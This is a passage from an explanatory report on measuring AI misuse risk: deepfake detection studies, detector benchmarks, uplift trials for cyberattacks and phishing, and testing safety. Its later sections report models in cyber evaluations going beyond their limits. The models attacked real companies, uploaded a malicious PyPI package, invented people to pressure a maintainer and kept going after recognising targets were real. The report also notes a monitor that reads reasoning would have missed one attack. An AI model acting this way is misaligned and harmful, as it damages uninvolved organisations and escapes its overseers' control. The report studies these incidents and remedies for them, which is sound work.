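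People seem to have become more suspicious since 2021, and the clips also seem to have become harder to tell apart. If only suspicion had increased, listeners would have caught more fakes than in 2021, about 80% of them at the 2026 rate of false alarms. They didn't, and d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. Better voice generators are the obvious explanation for the drop, but the two games didn't use the same clips, and some of the real recordings came from a collection published after 2021.

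### Confidence, practice and different audiences

Xue and colleagues showed 973 American adults silent synthetic videos of everyday scenes, which were not deepfakes because they didn't imitate real people. Participants' detection accuracy was 62.5%. On average, they had predicted almost exactly that, so they were not overconfident about their own scores. However, they overrated themselves relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Participants who were too sure about individual clips were also more willing to share clips with family or friends, though this correlation doesn't show that being too sure made them more willing.

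Ivory and colleagues found no significant link between how well people judged faces and how well they judged voices, so an employer who tests staff on fake photographs shouldn't assume that the best scorers will also recognise a cloned voice. With voices, people were often more confident when they were wrong.

The evidence on whether practice improves detection is mixed. Players of Müller and Choong's game were told the right answer after each clip. Their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, though some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not help them identify it.

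Most of these studies are also designed for people who can see and hear well. Ivory and colleagues, for instance, excluded people with hearing difficulties, which is reasonable in a psychology experiment but leaves out many potential victims of phone fraud. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested 80 people, of whom 49 were deaf, hard of hearing or users of cochlear implants. How well participants detected audio fakes depended on their access to sound.

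### Who made the fakes

How well people detect fakes in a test also depends on who made the fakes, although reports seldom present the results that way. Barrington and colleagues used a service that costs as little as $5 a month and gave it only two recordings of each speaker, so their clones represent what almost anyone could produce. Xue and colleagues screened their videos for realism, tried 58 of them on 100 people and kept 42, so their clips are closer to what someone could produce by taking the time to discard failures.

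Testing random clips from a generator can greatly understate how well it could deceive people, because someone can make many clips and use the best one. Suppose one in five clips would fool nearly everyone and the rest would fool nobody. A test of random clips would find that people catch about 80% of the fakes, but someone who makes ten clips has an 89% chance of getting at least one that is convincing. Evaluators should therefore test the best clip from each batch as well as the average one.

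### How detectors are scored

A detector gives each clip a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but raises more false alarms. Researchers can plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC).

The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real clips score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real clips.

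Detectors used to score an AUC close to 1 on researchers' test collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material in circulation: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. One audio detector, AASIST, fell from an AUC of 1.00 on its original test to 0.43. The best of the three main open-source video detectors fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

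Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative falls, so a detector that started with a perfect AUC of 1 would do no better than guessing after a 50% fall. The video figure is doubtful, because the scores listed for the three video detectors imply a fall of about 41%.

Part of the fall may come from the mix of clips in the collection rather than from newer fakes. People often submitted clips because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than an ordinary social media feed. Detectors also did worse on speech in languages other than English and on videos that mixed real and fake faces, which older test collections mostly lack.

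The best commercial detectors reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team relied partly on commercial detectors to label recordings when it couldn't settle by other means whether they were fake.

### Newer benchmarks

By 2026 the collection from 2024 was out of date, and Shykula and colleagues built DF26 from the output of seven newer video generators. They tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on another collection of face swaps and animated faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on DF26.

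Retraining a detector on newer fakes only sometimes improves it. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one of the generators, its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and its AUC on Grok Imagine's videos from 0.67 to 0.97. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered the average to 0.72. Retrained detectors therefore need to be tested on generators that weren't used in their training, since a malicious user may choose one of those.

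Detectors can also fail on ordinary home video. In early 2025 an American judge asked researchers at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. With consent, they put other people's faces into a real video of the judge, and detectors could not classify the results correctly. The camera moved a lot, and the axe swings partly hid the face.

The same researchers then compared 200 people with 95 detectors in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026). On phone-style home videos, people averaged 78.4% accuracy and the detectors 53.7%. On DF40, a standard benchmark with clearer footage, the figures were 74.3% and 61.0%. The detector figures are averages across academic designs trained on existing collections, whereas someone choosing a detector would want the best one.

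People mostly erred by accepting fakes, while the detectors mostly erred by flagging real videos. Combining their judgements therefore seems sensible, and it helped more on DF40 than on the home videos. On DF40, combining several people's judgements gave 89.0% accuracy, and adding the detectors raised this to 94.1%. On the home videos, people together reached 92.8%, and adding the detectors made no real difference to accuracy but removed the few remaining high-confidence errors.

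Software detects some synthetic media better than people do. The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) describes a study in which programs were up to 97% accurate on still faces, while people did better on video. In DF26, the LTX clips that people could not distinguish from real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors, which were evidently using traces that people can't see. Whether people or detectors do better therefore depends on the medium, the generator and the quality of the recording.

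Social media sites compress and resize what people upload, which changes its quality. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark on which most open-source detectors failed after simple changes in quality. A detector meant for a social network should therefore be tested on clips that have already been uploaded to one.

### The UK's evaluation framework

Buyers of detectors have trouble comparing them because researchers choose different measures. Chandra and colleagues complain that some papers report only AUC, others only accuracy, and others the error rate at one special threshold. The British government is working with Microsoft, other companies and academics on a common framework for evaluating all types of detection tools, according to its announcement *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*.

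The Paypers' *UK government develops deepfake detection evaluation framework* reports that the government announced the framework in February 2026, after a four-day challenge hosted by Microsoft with more than 350 participants, including INTERPOL. CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* says the challenge combined benchmark tests with a live, scenario-based event. The framework is meant to test detection tools against real threats, including abuse material, fraud and impersonation.

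Organising the tests by threat is a good idea, because the threats call for different thresholds and a single score would hide that difference. A bank may accept many false alarms on large transfers if each one requires only a call back to the customer. A court that wrongly rejects a genuine recording may do an injustice.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose people upload 1,000,000 videos to a site and 1,000 of them are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real videos. It flags 900 fakes and 9,990 real videos, so only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged videos are fake.

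The detector is nearly 99% accurate, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, because almost all of the uploads are real. The detector's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the videos it flagged to be fake. If half of the uploads were fake, as in most tests, about 99% of the videos it flagged would be fake even with its current false alarm rate.

Neither a benchmark nor the AUC can supply the base rate, which is the share of fakes in the material. The AUC stays the same whether one clip in two is fake or one in a thousand. Evaluators who know roughly where a detector will be used should report its hit rate at a false alarm rate the user could accept, and then estimate how many flagged items will be authentic.

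Having people check the flagged videos is of limited help. If viewers with the average rates from DF26 checked all 10,890, they would call about 2,870 of them fake, but only about 470 of those would be fake. They would also clear about 430 fakes that the detector had caught. These estimates assume that people and detectors err independently. Professional analysts should do considerably better. Chandra and colleagues, for instance, searched for the original source of each clip and didn't rely only on how it looked.

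### Watermarks and provenance records

Some generators mark their output as synthetic. A watermark is a pattern in the image or sound itself, usually too faint for people to notice, that matching software can read. A provenance record is information attached to a file about who or what made it and how it has changed since. It often includes a digital signature that reveals tampering.

When people share a file, compression, resizing or re-recording can weaken its watermark. A screenshot looks the same as the original picture but normally lacks its provenance record, which is separate from the picture itself. Evaluators can test for these losses by marking a large set of files, sending them through common apps and websites, and counting how many marks are still readable. The test should also include unmarked files, because software that finds watermarks in genuine photographs would lead to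 false accusations.

The evidence that marking helps is not strong. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which preceded Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition, says that warning labels and watermarks have "mixed efficacy" in helping people detect generated content. This finding concerns their effect on people, which may be weak even if every mark stays intact, because viewers have to notice a label and care about it.

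A generator's output also carries a watermark only if its maker adds one. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, point out that watermarking methods for speech typically assume that whole systems will adopt them. A malicious user can choose an open-weight model that adds no watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a clip is real. Survival tests are therefore most informative about people who use popular commercial products without thinking about detection.

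### Harm from a fake that everyone recognises

Detection tests can't measure the harm of sexual deepfakes, because that harm doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) describes making such an image as a violation of sexual privacy even before anyone shares it, and notes that survivors have called their experience sexual abuse. The *International AI Safety Report* says that damage to reputation and relationships can persist after the content is proven fake, because people often keep their first emotional reaction.

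*Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review, found that studies on identifying deepfakes often mention misuse but do not focus on gender-based violence. For this kind of abuse, a likeness test is more relevant than a detection test, because the harm depends on whether people recognise the victim. It also matters whether a product will make such images at all.

Experiments with other kinds of deepfake support the point about first reactions. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In one of the experiments, the average rating was 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those who first read that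 this particular video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group for whom background noise covered the confession.

The warning therefore removed a little under two thirds of the video's effect. Even participants who said they believed the warning were influenced by the video. But the official was fictional and participants had almost no other information about the person, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. A politician's voters or a victim's friends would know much more about the person. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) also found that a warning had a modest effect, though in one experiment it worked better when the person in the video seemed highly credible.

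### A volunteer is not a target

Ivory and colleagues point out that the instructions in a detection test probably make volunteers suspicious, so people may detect substantially fewer fakes in ordinary life. Volunteers know that some of the clips are fake, and their only task is to find them. They also seem to guess how many there are. Shykula and colleagues didn't tell participants that half of the clips were fake, but most participants called about half of them real. People answering their phones, however, expect almost every caller to be human.

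Researchers can test whether people notice a deepfake without being warned about it, which is closer to what happens on social media. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), some participants watched five genuine videos and others watched four genuine videos and a deepfake. The researchers then asked both groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. If both groups answer "yes" equally often, the deepfake has not attracted extra suspicion.

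Bhatti and colleagues tried to make the clips more realistic. They wrote openings for four scam calls, about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, and had both human speakers and AI voices read them in a calm or an urgent tone. Twenty-two listeners correctly told human from AI voices only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With so few listeners, and only two human and two AI voices, the result may largely reflect those particular voices. Bhatti and colleagues also report a sensitivity near zero, which would mean an accuracy of about 50% on an evenly split set of clips, so the 37.5% figure is uncertain.

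Even an urgent recording puts little pressure on a listener who has no money at stake. The AI voices were also generic and didn't imitate anyone the listeners knew. The employees in the $129 million fraud heard a familiar voice and were told to keep the matter secret.

A real target does have some advantages over a volunteer. They can ask a question that only the boss could answer or call back on a known number, and they may find the request odd even if the voice is perfect. An employee who follows a rule against approving payments by phone doesn't need to detect the clone. But suspicion may not be enough. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research on telephone scams, by Tu and colleagues, in which people often complied despite expressing suspicion.

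## Measuring what people achieve with AI help

In an uplift study, researchers give an AI system to one group of people, withhold it from a similar group, and compare what the two groups achieve. The participants stand in for the malicious user. In a related design, researchers study the targets instead, sending people messages made with and without AI and counting how many fall for each kind.

Little of this work has been published. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run uplift studies of language models or were running one in the summer of 2025. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six were mainly about biology. The others covered fields including software engineering, computer security, medicine and social science. Three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

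### Designing the trial

Evaluators first recruit people who resemble the expected users. Criminals rarely volunteer, so research teams mostly find participants through partner organisations, social media and personal contacts. Who they recruit can determine the result. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what unfamiliar programs do, a skill called reverse engineering that attackers use to look for flaws. With a language model's help, the novices' comprehension roughly doubled and matched the experts'. The experts gained little, and the model's false statements sometimes misled them about flaws. A trial with only experts would have shown almost no uplift.

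Next, the evaluator decides at random who gets the AI. This makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so a difference in results can be attributed to the AI or to luck. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which experienced teams did better with AI agents and less skilled teams did worse, the reverse of what Basque and colleagues found. But the article doesn't mention whether the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams were randomly assigned, so weak teams may have turned to AI because they were weak, and strong teams may already have had better tools.

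The control group usually has ordinary internet access, because a real attacker would, but that access now includes AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now include AI and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Strictly banning AI could make the control group unrealistic. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 159 of them had used language-model tools for it in the past year. If attackers resemble these testers, a group without AI represents the attackers of a few years ago. To judge what a new model adds, an evaluator would do better to give the control group last year's model.

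The choice of task in a trial matters as much as the choice of participants. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a trial in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory, and only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (about four people and five people, respectively). An intrusion trial built from written questions could likewise overstate how much AI helps people carry out an attack.

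Measured uplift also depends on the time limit. Suppose everyone would eventually finish a task, taking 6 to 10 hours without AI and half as long with it. With a five-hour limit, the success rate is 100% with AI and 0% without. With a ten-hour limit, it is 100% for both, so the success rates show no uplift. Recording how long people take, as well as whether they finish, avoids this problem.

Participants also know which group they are in, unlike most patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial, and those without the chatbot may give up early. Researchers can at least hide the groups from whoever marks the results, and publish their analysis plan beforehand so they can't pick a flattering measure later.

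### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 20% of people can complete an attack without AI and 30% can with it. By the usual standards, researchers want at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of people needed in each group is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

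With 30 people per group, the chance of detecting this ten-point difference is only about 15%. If 9 of 30 succeed with AI and 6 of 30 without, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 32. A null result from such a trial could therefore rule out only a very large effect, such as a jump from 20% to over 50%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two groups, would miss the ten-point gain more than three times in four.

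*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which draws on a trial run with volunteers, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and give up formal hypothesis tests. Watching ten people closely can reveal where they get stuck, but a developer deciding whether to release a model will also want some idea of how often an attack would succeed, which this method can't provide.

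### Trials of intrusion

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a similar challenge with Meta's Llama 3 405B. The non-experts completed 22% more phases with the model, and the experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished either challenge.

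The fixed order is a weakness because people may have done better in the second hour after practising in the first, or worse because they had a meeting to go to. Basque and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of two tasks each person did with AI. Even without the fixed order, the Llama 3 trial's groups of 31 were too small to show that the model gave no help. The trial is evidence against a dramatic effect from a 2024 chatbot, and is now mainly of historical interest.

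AISI then commissioned a larger trial from RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people three attack chains to complete, each covering an operation from start to finish. Half the participants had AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uplift was generally not significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

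An 18-point gain would be serious if it were real. Detecting one reliably takes about 70 novices per group if 10% succeed without AI, and more if that rate is closer to 50%. With 157 people divided by both skill and access, the groups would have averaged about 39. Completion rates could hardly have shown uplift on the harder chains, because someone who gets 90% of the way with a model's help, instead of 10% without it, still fails to complete the chain.

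Aguirre and colleagues also found that, within the chains, AI helped novices most with the first questions. They interpret this as help with basic skills and with the motivation to keep going. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference was not significant either. The comparison also includes only people who succeeded, and AI may have changed who succeeded.

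The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore tested models with their safeguards on, and its null result can't show whether the models lacked the ability to help or the safeguards prevented them from helping.

### A result overtaken before it appeared

The trial RAND published in May 2026 was already out of date, as its own researchers showed a month later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. In the trial, participants had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025.

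Both results can be right, because the trial measured what people did with a chatbot that gave advice, while the re-test measured software that carries out the attack itself. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That seems likely, since their prompts contained no real security knowledge. But the researchers who typed them knew the challenges and stepped in when a process hung. In at least one case, a model also saved time by building on what an earlier model had left in the target system. The re-test was not an uplift study, so it did not measure whether a novice would get as far.

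Paskov and colleagues list several remedies for a system that changes during a trial, including freezing a version of the model. Freezing keeps the comparison consistent, but the frozen model can still become obsolete. A quicker remedy is to re-run the tasks on each new model without people, as RAND did, and to repeat the human trial when the results change sharply.

### People and agents together

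The trial that Yu and colleagues published in November 2026 gave people an agent instead of a chatbot. They recruited 40 participants, paired them by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Pairing prevents one group from getting most of the most experienced people, which can easily happen by chance among 40 participants. Everyone had eight hours to attack a simulated network with an internal part that they could not reach directly from outside. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

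Each security finding received a score from 1 to 8. A score of 1 meant information with no demonstrated effect, and 8 meant complete control of a machine or its main function.

| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Obtained a finding inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
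| Average actions against forbidden targets | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

This is strong evidence of uplift. The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs, and 65% of people with AI got inside, compared with 15% of those without it. That difference was large enough to detect with only 20 people per group. However, AI didn't make everyone equal, since the highest score, 158, went to someone working without it.

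The agent found more than the average person with AI but never got inside. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that people and AI together can reach places that neither reaches easily alone. The recordings partly support this. Participants stepped in 1,131 times, nearly half the time to tell the agent what to do next, and most often when extending an attack that had already gained a foothold. But the agent had only one run, and ten would have made a much better comparison. Even if its true chance of getting inside were 65%, the same as for people with AI, it would fail about one run in three.

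Participants had permission to attack only certain machines, and 15 of the 20 with AI went beyond that permission at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without. About a fifth of the participants' interventions restricted or stopped the agent, often presumably to keep it within the rules. A criminal would not have to follow those rules and could have put that effort into the attack. However, the study did not score stealth, and an agent that probes every machine it can reach may be easier to notice.

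Stronger agents could leave the person with little to contribute. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes contestants reduced to checking an agent's output, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened range without any human help. With such a model, comparing people with and without AI mostly measures whether they can start the software. Comparing the agent alone with the agent and a person together is more useful. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) comes close to this by recording how 41 contestants used AI in a 24-hour hacking contest while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. If adding an expert changes the results but adding a novice does not, the danger from experts depends on their skill, and the danger from novices depends on little besides access to the model.

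### What volunteers lack

The volunteers in these trials did not need their attacks to succeed. Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan for completing the study, and Basque and colleagues gave a $50 gift card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives can have a dramatic effect on performance. A bonus for each stage would come closer to a criminal's reasons for persisting, though it would not give participants a criminal's contacts. Participants who break into a network also don't have to sell the data or launder a ransom, so a trial can show uplift in the technical work but not whether the crime would have been profitable.

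Differences in practice with AI are harder to deal with than differences in motive. Two people of equal security skill may get very different help from the same model because one has used agents daily for a year. Training everybody beforehand reduces the variation, but then the trial represents only trained users. Basque and colleagues recruited people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, so even their novices had experience with AI. An evaluator could record experience with AI separately, as Yu and colleagues did when forming their pairs, and report results for beginners and for regular users.

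These gaps can bias the result in either direction. Volunteers may be less persistent than criminals, which could understate the danger. But they also work on a target the organisers know is breakable, with the equipment set up for them and no risk of arrest, which could overstate it.

### Measuring the target

For phishing, the recipient's behaviour matters most, and measuring it is simple in principle. Researchers write several kinds of message, assign recipients to them at random, and count the clicks.

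Heiding and colleagues ran two phishing experiments. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people designed using a method called the V-Triad. Between 30 and 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, and 69 to 79% clicked on the human-designed ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an AI system researched each recipient and wrote a personal message. The system found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases.

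| Type of email in the 2024 experiment | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam emails from online databases | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

The uplift depends on the attacker. AI raises the click rate by 42 percentage points for someone who would otherwise copy old scams, but only saves time for someone who can already write like an expert. That time may be worth more to a gang that sends thousands of messages. The equal click rates for experts and AI are also imprecise, because telling 54% from 44% takes nearly 390 recipients per group. Recipients who click may still decline to enter a password or send money.

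Simulating the victims is cheaper than testing real people. Wan and colleagues had language models play the victim in 250 conversations per model, and another model helped grade how persuasive the attacker was. Four people also graded a small sample, and their scores correlated closely with the automated ones (0.89). This shows that the software grades conversations much as people do, but not whether a real employee would have opened the attachment, which is what a phishing test is meant to measure.

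In a target experiment the attacker is usually a researcher, so the result applies to users who are good at prompting. Evaluators could combine the two designs by asking novices to write the messages, half of them with AI, and sending these to consenting recipients. The effective sample would then be smaller than the number of recipients, because everyone who hears from a clumsy author is less likely to click. For example, if 20 novices each write to 50 people and a tenth of the variation in clicking comes from differences between authors, the 1,000 recipients give an effective sample of 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 170.

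The same approach would work for cloned voices. Employees who had agreed to an unannounced test would get a call from a clone of their manager's voice, a human mimicking the manager or an unfamiliar colleague, each asking them to reset a password. Researchers would record whether they did. The comparison with the human mimic is the important one because criminals could already hire a mimic. The calls from the unfamiliar colleague would show how many people comply no matter who asks.

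### The gap for deepfakes

There is far less evidence about people who make deepfakes than about the viewers tested in the previous section's detection studies. Paskov and colleagues do not list synthetic media among the fields in their set of uplift studies, but that set is small and includes some work they do not describe.

A trial of deepfake makers could be much smaller than one of intruders. If 80% of novices could produce a passable voice clone with a commercial tool and 20% could with ordinary audio software, the formula above gives about seven people per group, so twenty would be more than enough. But the result wouldn't be surprising, because Barrington and colleagues had already made convincing clones with a cheap commercial service. A more useful trial would compare a new tool with existing ones and measure what still varies, such as the minutes of work, the number of photographs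 or recordings needed, and whether the clone works in a live conversation.

For sexual deepfakes, most of the uplift may come from how little effort a product takes to use. Someone who would never learn photo editing might still type one sentence. A trial that pays volunteers to finish a task can't measure this, because the payment gives them a reason to continue when they might otherwise have given up. Researchers could instead set a harmless equivalent, such as putting a consenting adult's face into a holiday scene, and record how many people give up with each tool when they are free to stop.

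## Running the tests without causing harm

Evaluators cannot always find a harmless equivalent of the misuse they want to test, and a realistic test can become actual misuse. A model that is supposed to break into a simulated company may break into a real one. A tester who checks whether an image generator can make child abuse material may end up possessing some. Evaluators can limit the potential damage, but often only by making the tests less realistic.

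### Models that attacked real systems

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a model meant to attack a simulated network had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had also invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

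AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The runs weren't independent, so the large difference between the models may be misleading. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

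By then, Anthropic was already searching its own records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth. All four happened during capture-the-flag tasks built by the security company Irregular. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

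| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
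| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that ran it to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that the internet was simulated, and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

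Other developers' models also got online from Irregular's tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed passwords until one worked at one company, and used credentials from a public repository at the other two. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Meta confirmed one break-in, which *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) attributes to a configuration error. An OpenAI model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as a fictional target.

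These counts are not a reliable way to judge which developer's models behave best. The companies shared an evaluator, and some may have searched their records more thoroughly than others. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts.

The evaluators in these cases were not malicious users, but they had told the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards, as a malicious user would try to do. The models took companies' data even though the evaluators meant no harm.

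### Open connections and impossible tasks

The open connection at Irregular was a mistake. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Testing every route to the internet beforehand and choosing fictional names that no real company uses are easy precautions that would have helped.

AISI had deliberately given its models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the simulated networks the models were allowed to attack and some systems they were not, but it set no rules for using the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. That error can't fully explain why the model went out of bounds, because it also did so in runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

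In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people want), but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling the model in the prompt to stay within the exercise is therefore worthwhile, but it can't replace a closed connection.

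In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

### AISI's changes and the loss of realism

Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It paused all related evaluations, disabled internal access to the most capable models, and later announced three changes:

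- **Internet access.** Staff must justify connecting a test to the internet, and finer controls will limit what a connected model can reach.
- **Live monitoring.** Software will watch each test as it runs and flag or block actions outside its limits. The activity in July had begun three days before anyone noticed it.
- **Test design.** Designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its task, restrict in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

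On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

The monitoring will work better if it doesn't rely on the model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of its incidents. Those that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated.

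Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, because a real attacker can look up a manual, download a program or write to an employee. If a model fails without the internet, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the skill or just a piece of information. Success is easier to interpret. The two Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy range without internet access, so they evidently didn't need it for that task.

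It would therefore make sense to run the sealed version first and consider opening a connection only if the model fails. Even then, a local copy of common tools and manuals may be enough. However, a local copy contains no people to deceive, so it could not have revealed the behaviour that alarmed AISI in July. To test for that behaviour, evaluators need simulated people. AISI reported in September that, in a fully simulated test, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models.

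Safety measures also take time. Reuters reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks while it added safeguards.

### When the test result is illegal

Evaluators can test cyber attacks on a fake network, but they have no safe substitute for a child abuse image. UK law prohibits making or possessing one, even if the child is invented. A tester who shows that a model can generate one may therefore have committed a crime. A minister told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

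The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that would give authorised testers a defence, so they could test lawfully. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government gave AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). AISI and the Home Office are to design the conditions with outside experts. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* lists preventing leaks and protecting researchers' wellbeing among the aims.

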